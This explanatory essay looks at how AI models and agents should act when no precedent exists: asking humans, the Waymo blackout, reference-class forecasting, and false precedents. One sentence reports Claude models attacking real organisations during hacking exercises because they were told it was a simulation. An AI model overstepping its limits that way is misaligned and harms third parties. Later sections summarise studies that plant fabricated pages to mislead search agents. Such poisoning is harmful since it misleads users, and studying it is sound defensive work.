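People can also supply information that no precedent contains, such as what they meant by a request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request to count "quick pit stops" in a database that doesn't define "quick". A model might find a sensible threshold by reading about motor racing, but it still wouldn't know which threshold the user had in mind.

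Permission is different again, because a person grants it by answering. A model might correctly predict that a shop manager would approve a refund, but it still lacks permission until the manager says yes. Knowing more doesn't remove the need to ask, unless the manager has left a standing instruction that the model can look up.

### Can an agent ask less and less and stay safe?

An agent that asks about everything is useless. Two theoretical papers examine whether an agent can gradually stop asking and still avoid disaster.

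*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that learns from rewards and can hand any decision to a mentor, such as a human. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, which are possible accounts of how its actions lead to observations and rewards. It assigns each model a probability of being true and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their probabilities add up to more than β, a number just below 1. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

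The agent also draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It defers to the mentor if this estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero.

Now let E be some event that has never happened in the agent's history. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the one to cause E for the first time, with a probability of at least

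1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the starting weight of the true world-model, and the constant c relates w to the weight of a variant that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward forever after. Until E happens, the variant fits the agent's experience exactly as well as the true model does, so no evidence can rule it out. If β is high enough, the agent still considers the variant, and in the worst case causing E is worth nothing. The agent therefore does something else, or defers if every option is worth nothing. If c × w is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires a β of 0.99999.

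This result is useful because designers don't have to list the bad events in advance, or even know how to define them. Over time the agent also does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring goes to zero. But the assumptions are strong. The true world must be among the agent's models, the mentor's behaviour must be among its models of mentors, and recognising E must not take too much computation. Actual rewards must also stay above some positive minimum. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent can only be run with very simple models, and offer it as a guide for approximations.

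Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, manage without the collection of world-models. At each step their agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Every action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through all T steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus its own. Plaut and colleagues assume that answers carry over between similar situations. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor would do in situation x′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most

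L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a constant. Even so, their first result is negative. If the share of steps on which an agent asks goes to zero, its regret in the worst case approaches 1. In other words, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one reveals nothing about the right action in the next. An agent that asks fewer times than there are regions has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up.

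The result changes if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that is simple enough to learn. The agent has to know a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension, two measures of how complicated its patterns can get. With the VC dimension, the situations must also be somewhat spread out instead of hand-picked by an adversary. If the situations stay within a bounded range, then leaving out constants,

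regret is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T

questions are at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × log T

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Both the regret and the share of steps spent asking go to zero as T grows, so the agent can become safe and self-sufficient together.

It may take a very long time, though. Ignoring the logarithm, the theorem's upper limit on the share of steps spent asking shrinks as T^(−1/(4n+2)). Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps with one feature, and more than four trillion times as many with ten. A real agent might do much better than the limit.

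### Whose history counts

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, but it occasionally asks the mentor what to do, at random times. It also asks when the situation is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. This resembles the test for world novelty, which also compares the smallest distance with a threshold, but here the record contains only the agent's own questions and the mentor's answers.

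In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, "unprecedented" also means only that something has never happened in the agent's own history. The agent can't distinguish its first kangaroo from an animal that nobody has ever seen. It may well ask about its first dark traffic light and its first school bus, although millions of people would give the same answers.

A shared record would remove most of these questions. Suppose 1,000 copies of an agent each encounter the same 50 unfamiliar kinds of situation, and one answer is enough for each kind. They ask 50,000 questions if each copy asks separately, 50 if they share the answers, and five if a handbook also covers 45 of the kinds. This fits Cohen and Hutter's framework, since they note that a long run of mentor-led actions before the agent starts would strengthen the guarantee. Other people's experience could serve the same purpose if it is reliable and applies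 to the agent's circumstances.

The record would have to include how each case turned out. The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event, so once the agent's history contains a crash, the guarantee no longer covers crashes. The agent then has to learn from the recorded outcome that crashes are bad.

### Do language models ask when they should?

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) introduced KnowNo, an early attempt to make robots ask at the right time. A language model proposes several possible actions, and a statistical technique called conformal prediction discards the implausible ones. It sets the cut-off using past examples with known answers, so that the right action stays on the list in, say, 90% of cases. If one action is left, the robot carries it out, and if several are left, it asks for help. A robot told to fetch the cup from a table with two cups would ask which one.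 The 90% rate depends on new situations resembling the past examples, so the method is least reliable when a situation is unlike them.

More recent agents often have a tool for asking the user but don't use it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions with each of three models on simulated office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of the sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2 was on average 43% of the way through its work and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 50% of the way through. Not asking was sometimes harmless, because the wider set of tasks includes some that an agent can complete without the missing information.

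Trinh and colleagues took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each, 1,131 in total. To exclude harmless gaps, they kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the information. A language model played the human helper and revealed a missing piece only if the tested model asked about it. The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts, and the share of gaps its questions resolved.

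| Model | Database tasks: told everything | Had to ask | Gaps resolved | Programming tasks: told everything | Had to ask | Gaps resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

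The drop in success makes the models look worse at asking than they are, because a model has to resolve every gap to pass. A model with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four in a typical task in only about 14% of attempts. But the rates of resolved gaps in the table are poor too, and no model resolved 40% of the gaps on the programming tasks.

Asking everything at the start would not have fixed this, because most gaps became visible only once the work was under way. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in a database task when it had access to the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

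Tang and colleagues tested whether models ask about the right things. Their 43 planning tasks include routing vehicles and scheduling staff, and an operator knows facts that are missing from the records. The loss of a plan is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of knowing a fact h is then

Δ = min over all plans of max(loss if h is false, loss if h is true)

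Δ is the loss the agent risks, even with the safest plan, if it doesn't find out the answer. If the same plan is best whatever the answer is, Δ is zero and the question isn't worth asking. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best blend unchanged, so the agent needn't ask about it. The price of maltose does change the best blend, so it may be worth asking about.

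Many of the facts that mattered had a counterpart that sounded equally important but didn't affect the plan. For example, one vehicle's early return might change the routes, while another's would not. Questions from four frontier models uncovered only slightly more of the facts that mattered (39% to 52%) than of the irrelevant counterparts (32% to 41%). The models' first plans were impossible to carry out in 58% to 98% of the tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

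The tasks were harder than real life because the operator was allowed to answer only questions about specific objects, so "Any other constraints?" got no useful reply. A real dispatcher would probably have mentioned the driver who had to be back by 10:00.

In other ways, real people were less helpful than the simulated ones that most such tests use. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people. When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. The agent still recovered well. About a third of its first plans were unworkable, but the share fell to 7.6% after people rejected plans and the agent revised them. Recovering this way is fine for a draft schedule, but a model has to ask before it takes an action that can't be undone.

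### What happened when hundreds of cars asked at once

Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco had the opposite problem from these agents and asked for help too often. During the power cut of December 2025, they already had a rule to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they still sent remote workers a large number of requests to confirm that it was safe to cross.

Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, and for several hours the cars crossed dark junctions without much trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal and replies slowed, and at about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service.

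Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. That total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the effect of the requests. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo had earlier given regulators the same explanation but refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company did say that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

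Waymo told a city hearing in March that it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The company's phone line for emergency services was also overwhelmed, and one 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

A made-up example shows why a system like this can work for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose 600 cars each reach a dark traffic light every ten minutes, and 20 remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If the cars ask at a quarter of the lights, they send 15 requests a minute and hardly wait. If they ask at half of the lights, they start sending 30 a minute, more than the workers can answer. The queue then grows until about 200 cars are waiting, each for around ten minutes, and the 400 still moving send only 20 requests a minute.

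Human drivers also faced dark lights all over the city that evening, but each could decide alone. Waymo's cars run much the same software, so whatever makes one car ask is likely to make hundreds ask, and in a large event they all encounter it at the same time. A company that plans its staffing around unrelated questions will then have far too few people. Asking also no longer carries the fixed penalty used in the expected-cost rule, because every request makes the other cars wait longer.

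The self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the robotaxi gridlock looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests the gridlock would be hard to clear if remote assistance treated each car separately, because some robotaxis were blocking others.

Waymo's remedy works like a small shared record, letting one person answer for the whole fleet. The company can now mark a whole region as blacked out, and it gets an alert when cars suddenly send more requests about dark traffic lights. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

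A single answer can also be wrong for the whole fleet or at particular junctions. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and an officer's signals overrule the four-way stop. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 partly because of problems at junctions under manual control. A car that has been told about the blackout still needs to detect the officer, and may need to ask again.

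### When the helper is wrong or has stopped paying attention

The person a model asks can be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

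The car would have done better to keep waiting. A model can avoid some such errors by combining a person's reply with its own evidence. Suppose a car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and helpers give the wrong answer 5% of the time. After one "No", Bayes' rule still gives a 32% chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for the car to drive past children. After a second "No" from someone who judged independently, the chance is about 2%. Asking a second person does little harm when the car has already stopped safely.

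When a model needs a person's permission, its own confidence doesn't entitle it to overrule a "no". If it does so, it has ignored the person it was supposed to ask. It can still question a "yes" that seems to be based on a misunderstanding.

The theoretical guarantees don't protect against bad mentors either. Plaut and colleagues measure the agent's regret relative to its mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have no regret and still cause a catastrophe. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, the agent avoids being the first to cause an event, but the mentor may cause it.

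Helpers may also get tired, or approve requests out of habit. If 999 out of 1,000 requests are fine, someone who always clicks yes is right 99.9% of the time and has little reason to look closely at the next one. Badly chosen questions make this worse. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, only 26% to 57% of the models' questions addressed one of the gaps, though some of the others may have been sensible questions about something else.

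A model can ask less often by looking up whatever a record already answers and saving questions for cases where the reply could change the action. It can also ask questions like "What are the lights on the bus doing?", which are harder to answer without looking than yes-or-no questions. A company can mix in requests to which it already knows the answer to check whether its staff are still paying attention. None of this helps if the person knows no better than the model what to do, since even a prompt and confident reply may then be only a guess.

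## What should a model do when no precedent exists?

Sometimes a model searches well, asks the right people and still finds no earlier case. Before acting as if none exists, it should doubt that conclusion, because people often call a situation unprecedented when it is only new to them.

### Calling a case unprecedented too soon

The best evidence of this mistake comes from project management. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) studied planners' tendency to see their own projects as one of a kind. They contacted 365 organisations, obtained records of finished IT projects from 34, and interviewed the leaders of 219 projects. Each leader rated, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others.

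Projects with higher ratings went further over budget. For the 167 projects with usable cost data, the researchers fitted the line

actual cost / estimated cost = 0.89 + 0.049u

where u is the leader's rating. By this line, a project rated 1 costs about 6% less than planned and a project rated 10 about 38% more. The slope is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 9 percentage points per step. A second model put the risk of an extreme overrun (76% or more) at 1% for the lowest rating and 37% for the highest, although the coefficients printed in the paper give about 30% for the highest. The researchers found no significant link with delays or with the benefits delivered, for which they had less data.

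They then checked whether the projects really were unique, and for all 59 rated 7 or more, they found a similar earlier project in the same organisation or industry. *The Uniqueness Trap*, a shorter article for managers by Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, describes a logistics company whose Czech project had a rating of 10. The company was installing a standard warehouse package that it already ran for clients in nearly 1,000 other places. The project manager explained that nobody had used it in the Czech Republic before.

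The shorter article concludes that the bias caused the overruns, but the study can't establish that. The leaders gave their ratings after the projects had ended, so a large overrun may have made a project seem unique in hindsight. The rating scale also mixed two kinds of novelty. A 7 meant the project was unique to parts of the team or its users, and a 10 meant it was truly one of a kind. A team doing something for the first time may overspend through inexperience, even if it knows that others have done it.

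The study is about people, and models may not share the bias to the same degree. But a model makes the Czech manager's mistake whenever it assumes no precedent exists because it saw none in training, or gives too much weight to a search that found nothing when a precedent is still more likely than not.

### Comparing the case with a class of similar ones

Flyvbjerg and colleagues advise planners to assume that someone, somewhere has done something like their project. One of their remedies is *reference-class forecasting*, which predicts a project's outcome from the outcomes of similar projects, not from the details of the plan. If 20 of 100 similar projects went at least 50% over budget, the new project has about a 20% chance of doing the same. A planner who can accept that risk adds 50% to the estimate.

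The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once ignored such a forecast. He and some colleagues expected to finish a textbook in about two years. When Kahneman asked, the one experienced member of the group said that about 40% of similar books were never finished and that he could recall none that had taken less than seven years. The group carried on as before and took eight years.

One objection to the method is that choosing the class requires judgement. The Czech project belonged to the class of installations of that package, which were routine by then. It also belonged to the class of installations in a country where the manager could find no developer who had worked with the software, and those may go much worse. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class fits the new case better but contains fewer examples, and there is no formula for how narrow the class should be.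 A planner who wants a low budget can also pick the class that gives one.

The same objection applies to the finding that unique projects hardly exist. When a participant at a conference proposed mobile texting as a unique project, others replied that it had forerunners in the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine. At that level of generality, everything has a precedent. Someone who knew the history of the telegraph might have predicted that texting would grow slowly and then fast, but not how many people would use it or when. Similarly, most of the 23 projects with the highest ratings replaced complex old computer systems. Other companies had done that, but a particular old system may have been unusual in ways that determined the cost of replacing it.

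A model can limit the effect of a poor choice of reference class by choosing several reasonable classes before it looks at their outcomes. If the classes give similar forecasts, the choice among them doesn't matter much. If the forecasts differ, the model should report the range and identify which difference between the classes causes it.

### Acting without a precedent

In 2004 the Swedish government wanted the nuclear industry to pay in advance for closing its power plants and storing the waste, but no country had yet carried out a planned closure of a whole fleet of reactors. A civil servant asked Flyvbjerg to estimate the cost, and Flyvbjerg at first replied that he couldn't help.

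A model facing a problem without precedent should start by breaking it into parts, since many of the parts will have precedents. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that teams at a large international bank thought their IT programmes were unique, but found useful experience elsewhere in the bank once they had split the work into tasks, such as moving data to a new system. The combination of parts may still be new, as it was in the San Francisco blackout, so the model also has to consider how the parts affect one another.

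For the parts that remain, a model can reason by analogy, provided it says where the analogy fails. The Swedish official had read Flyvbjerg's work on cost overruns in roads, bridges and railways. He noticed that consultants had estimated a lower cost risk for closing reactors than Flyvbjerg had found for these projects. That made no sense, because people have been building roads for centuries and had hardly any experience of closing reactors. He proposed using the transport figures as a minimum.

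This analogy is useful because the official knew which way it was wrong. Closing reactors takes longer and is less familiar, and both differences point to a higher risk. If a model can't tell which way a difference pushes the answer, it can conclude much less from the analogy.

Next, the model should prefer actions that it or someone else can undo. The Swedish government could start collecting money based on the minimum and adjust the payments as it learned more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an everyday example. A user asks for help deleting old promotional emails, and the model offers to archive them instead. For irreversible steps, the document recommends making a backup first, doing a dry run, and recording what the model did and how to repair it.

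A small trial can turn a bad bet into a good one. Suppose a shop's model has an untested way of handling 1,000 orders. There is an 80% chance that it works and saves $1 per order, and a 20% chance that it fails and costs $5 per order. The expected results are

all the orders at once: 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $5,000 = −$200

20 orders first, stopping if it fails: 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $100 = $780

The second line depends on 20 orders being enough to reveal the fault. Some faults appear only at scale, as Waymo found after handling smaller outages well.

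The model should also tell the people affected that it has found no precedent. It should describe its search, name the analogy it is relying on, identify which part is a guess, and explain how to stop the action. They can then refuse or watch for the most likely problems, and someone may remember an earlier case. The model should consult a mentor first if it can.

Finally, the model should record what happened, including failures and near misses. A deployed model usually doesn't retain what it learns from a single task, so the record must be stored outside the model, where another system or a person will find it. The doctors who reported the first H5N5 patient left this kind of record for anyone treating a later case.

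### How courts decide without precedent

Courts have long dealt with questions that lack precedent. A *case of first impression* raises a legal question that no court with authority over the judge has answered. An Ohio judge can have such a case even if Texas courts settled the question years ago. Those rulings don't bind the judge, but lawyers will cite them as "persuasive authority" and the judge may follow them. So lawyers already distinguish a question that is new to one court from one that is new to every court.

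The best-known American example is *Pierson v. Post*, which the Supreme Court of New York decided in 1805. Lodowick Post was chasing a fox with his hounds across unowned land when Jesse Pierson, who could see the chase, killed the fox and took it. Post sued. The majority found that most English cases on wild animals didn't fit, because they depended on English statutes or concerned disputes between a hunter and a landowner. It turned instead to Roman law and European legal scholars, and held that chasing an animal doesn't make it yours. It also reasoned that a clear rule would prevent quarrels. The dissenting judge, Brockholst Livingston, thought the court should have left the matter to hunters, who had their own customs. The equivalent for a model is to ask someone whose knowledge isn't in the documents.

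The judges had to show this reasoning, and modern courts are often formally required to do so. California's constitution requires its appellate courts to give written decisions with reasons. The state's court rules also favour publishing an opinion that establishes a new rule of law, so that later courts can use it. In a case of first impression, a good opinion explains why the nearest earlier cases don't settle the question, which principles or outside rulings the court relied on, and what consequences the new rule would have. A model can cover the same points when it explains a decision that has no precedent.

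Models differ from courts, though. A model can often decline to decide or leave the decision to someone else, whereas a judge generally can't refuse because the law is silent. Article 4 of the French Civil Code makes such a refusal an offence. A judge also hears from both sides, and a higher court can reverse the ruling. A model usually has no one arguing against it, so it should put the best argument against its own analogy where a person can read it. Nobody has given the model a court's authority either, so its improvised answer shouldn't become a rule for thousands of other copies until a person has reviewed it.

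### What developers tell their models

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a statement of the values and behaviour it wants from them. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, partly because rules "often fail to anticipate every situation" and judgement can adapt to new ones. They favour firm rules where errors would be severe, where individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would invite manipulation. Anthropic also says it explains its principles to Claude instead of just listing them because a model needs to generalise to use good judgement in novel situations.

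Both halves of this advice apply to an unprecedented case. No rule anticipates it, which favours judgement, but nobody has been able to test the model's judgement on anything like it, which favours firm limits. The model can use both if the limits cover the worst outcomes and judgement covers the rest.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec is more specific about actions. An agent and its user should agree on what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and ask. If the user's goals are unclear, the agent should minimise irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. A precedent can be missing even when the goals are clear. A mayor could tell a model exactly what she wants during a flood unlike any before it, and neither she nor the model could predict what a plan would do. The Spec also tells models to keep side effects small in general, which would help the mayor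 too.

Under another of its rules, a model should act as if its side effects are real, even if it is probably in a simulation, unless someone has explicitly instructed otherwise. A rule with an exception worded like this one might not have stopped Claude models from attacking real organisations during hacking exercises, because Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation.

Neither the constitution's passage on rules and judgement nor the Spec's sections on autonomy and side effects separates what is new to the model from what is new to the world. A model that doesn't make this distinction may rely on its own judgement and improvise an answer about Bulgaria's currency when it could look one up, or it may be too cautious and bother people about cases that a handbook covers. A better instruction would be to find out first whether anyone has dealt with the situation, and to improvise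 or take extra care only if no one has.

OpenAI has since revised the Spec, and its *Model Release Notes* say the version of 18 August 2026 clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both changes could affect how models respond to unfamiliar events, since ChatGPT treated the real capture of Maduro as a false premise.

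Models also don't always follow such texts. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) found that GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Spec on 87% of 596 test prompts. The prompts are mostly simple everyday requests and don't cover agents that act in the world, so the figure is weak evidence of how a model would behave without precedent.

### What caution costs

A default of caution looks attractive when nobody knows what will happen. Let q be the chance that acting as usual causes a harm of size H, and let c be the cost of a cautious step that would prevent it. The step is worth taking when

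c < qH

For the first H5N5 patient, isolation passes this test easily. It takes up a room and some staff time, and the hospital can end it at any time. If the virus turned out to spread between people, treating the patient on an open ward could start an outbreak. If an outbreak would be 100,000 times as bad as the inconvenience of isolation, then isolation is worthwhile even if the chance of an outbreak is only 1 in 10,000.

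Waymo's cars in San Francisco were in the opposite situation. At most junctions q was small, because the software could already handle a dark traffic light, while the harm from waiting for confirmation grew with every car that did the same. Waiting in the road was therefore not a neutral choice. Askell and colleagues make the same point about assistants when they write that unhelpfulness "is never trivially 'safe'".

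A model can also limit its caution to the parts of a situation that lack precedent. A hospital that isolates the H5N5 patient can still treat a fever or low oxygen in the usual way, because those have plenty of precedent.

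## How can a model avoid being misled by false precedents?

A model that looks outside its training for a precedent will sometimes find a false one. Someone may have made up the earlier case, or the case may be real but differ from the present one in a way that matters. A model is easy to deceive if it accepts every report that the world has changed, but if it rejects such reports, it will deny real events, as ChatGPT did with the capture of Maduro.

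Chatbots have become more likely to accept false claims. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly asks them about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of responses that spread a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The share that answered without spreading the claim also rose, from 51% to 65%, so the chatbots became both more helpful and more misleading. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes both changes to developers making chatbots decline less often and giving them access to the web.

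Going back to declining to answer wouldn't solve the problem, because a user who has read a false story and gets no answer still has only the false story. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often refused to answer.

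### How far a report should move a doubtful model

By Bayes' rule, a report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false)

Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability, or odds of 1 to 99, to a country having just changed its currency. Suppose also that the likelihood ratio is 4 for a user's remark and 10 for a web page or a news outlet. These numbers are made up to illustrate how evidence accumulates.

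| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1% |
| One user's claim | 4 | 4% |
| One web page | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent outlets | 100 | 50% |
| Three independent outlets | 1,000 | 91% |
| Ten independent outlets | 10 billion | over 99.99999% |
| Ten copies of one web page | 10 | 9% |

A single user or page shouldn't convince the model that a precedent is real, and ten copies of a page are no stronger evidence than the original. Sites that copy a published story will repeat it whether it is true or false, so each copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change how probable the model thinks the story is.

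Real outlets are only partly independent, because they use the same news agencies and read each other. NewsGuard describes a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au both carried it, and chatbots then repeated it. If one false story in 1,000 spreads to all ten outlets in the table, the ten together can't multiply the odds that a story is true by more than 1,000. That is no more evidence than three fully independent outlets would provide.

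The ratio also shrinks when someone has a reason to lie. A customer who wants a refund may tell a shop's chatbot that the refund policy has changed, whether or not it has, so the claim is very weak evidence.

The same formula may explain why Gemini 3 dismissed real search results. If a model expects staged evidence that looks just like real evidence, every ratio is close to 1 and no number of articles can change its conclusion. The model should take into account that hardly anyone fakes ten front pages in ordinary use, even though someone could.

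### How false precedents reach a model

The simplest false precedent is invented news. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine.

People can also plant pages for a model to find, so many pages making the same claim may come from one source. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in a year and aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing AmigoNews.net, part of a network of 13 fake news sites, for a false claim about a petition to impeach Taiwan's president.

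A third kind is a false claim that a rule or practice has changed since the model's training. Such claims are hard to defend against because the model is right to think its memory is out of date. A developer who teaches a model to doubt its old knowledge may make this deception easier.

Real precedents can also mislead a model when no one is trying to deceive it. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Four of the models it tested mistook a video of a London march in September 2025 for one of a march in May 2026. Several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and some gave outdated rules as current. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that even true evidence can lead agents to accept a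 false rumour. A model therefore has to check that each source applies to the case, as well as that it is accurate.

### How often chatbots accept false news

Six chatbots with web access did fairly well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, debunking false stories about three-quarters of the time. The testers chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, and put all 30 to the chatbots in mid-July. A response counted as a debunking if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

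NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, this time counting a failure only when a tool didn't challenge a story at all. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

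Some responses that NPR didn't count as debunkings contained a weak warning. For example, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. A note that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its response.

All 15 stories were false, so a chatbot that denied everything would have scored perfectly. The result measures how readily chatbots believe false stories, but not whether they would also deny true ones.

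From February 2026, Full Fact staff asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each claim just before publishing a fact check, and asked again afterwards. In five months they recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. In most cases the model accepted a fake or mislabelled image, but in at least four it denied something real. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated this after the fact check was published. Grok corrected one mistake about Zohran Mamdani and then denied that he was mayor of New York.

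Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors can't be turned into a rate. Google complained that the charity had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images. OpenAI's objection is reasonable, but a model that can't see a picture should say so instead of vouching for it.

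Timing may explain part of the difference between the two tests. Many of NPR's stories had been circulating for weeks or months, long enough for corrections to appear, whereas Full Fact first asked its questions before it had published its own correction. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. This is often the case in the first hours after an event.

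### Do models count copies as separate sources?

One false article can outweigh several true ones. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models on a fictional web of 15,476 articles, so that they couldn't answer from memory. Putting a single false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several true articles usually contradicted it. GPT-5 made barely more tool calls per question (6.6 instead of 6.5), and the models generally remained confident. In a small comparison group, people's accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%.

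Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely on whatever ranks first. Two later studies of other systems found that rank made little difference, so the false article's detailed, plausible content may have mattered more. In one of them, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues planted misleading documents in the work of agents that write research reports. A source's style and apparent authority affected whether the agents adopted a false conclusion, while documents added after the first had limited influence.

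In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with fabricated ones that promoted a particular product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it in 0.0% of cases, the lowest rate, and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, the highest. On average, one page with forged credentials succeeded 14.2% of the time, and three pages that seemed independent succeeded 24.8% of the time. Three pages that cited one another succeeded most often, at 37.2%, although citations of a single original add almost no evidence.

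Repeating one source didn't help the attacker in that study, but it did work on older open models. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 such models conflicting tables of facts about fictional people and places. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user. Showing the same user's table twice shifted their preference by about 30 percentage points on average, enough that they sided with the user. Attributing a single copy to two different users shifted it by only about 6 points. The models were responding to the amount of text when they should have been counting sources. Telling them to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

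The newer models seem to have learned to discount plain repetition. They still have trouble with copies that look like separate sources, such as the same story posted across a network of fake news sites.

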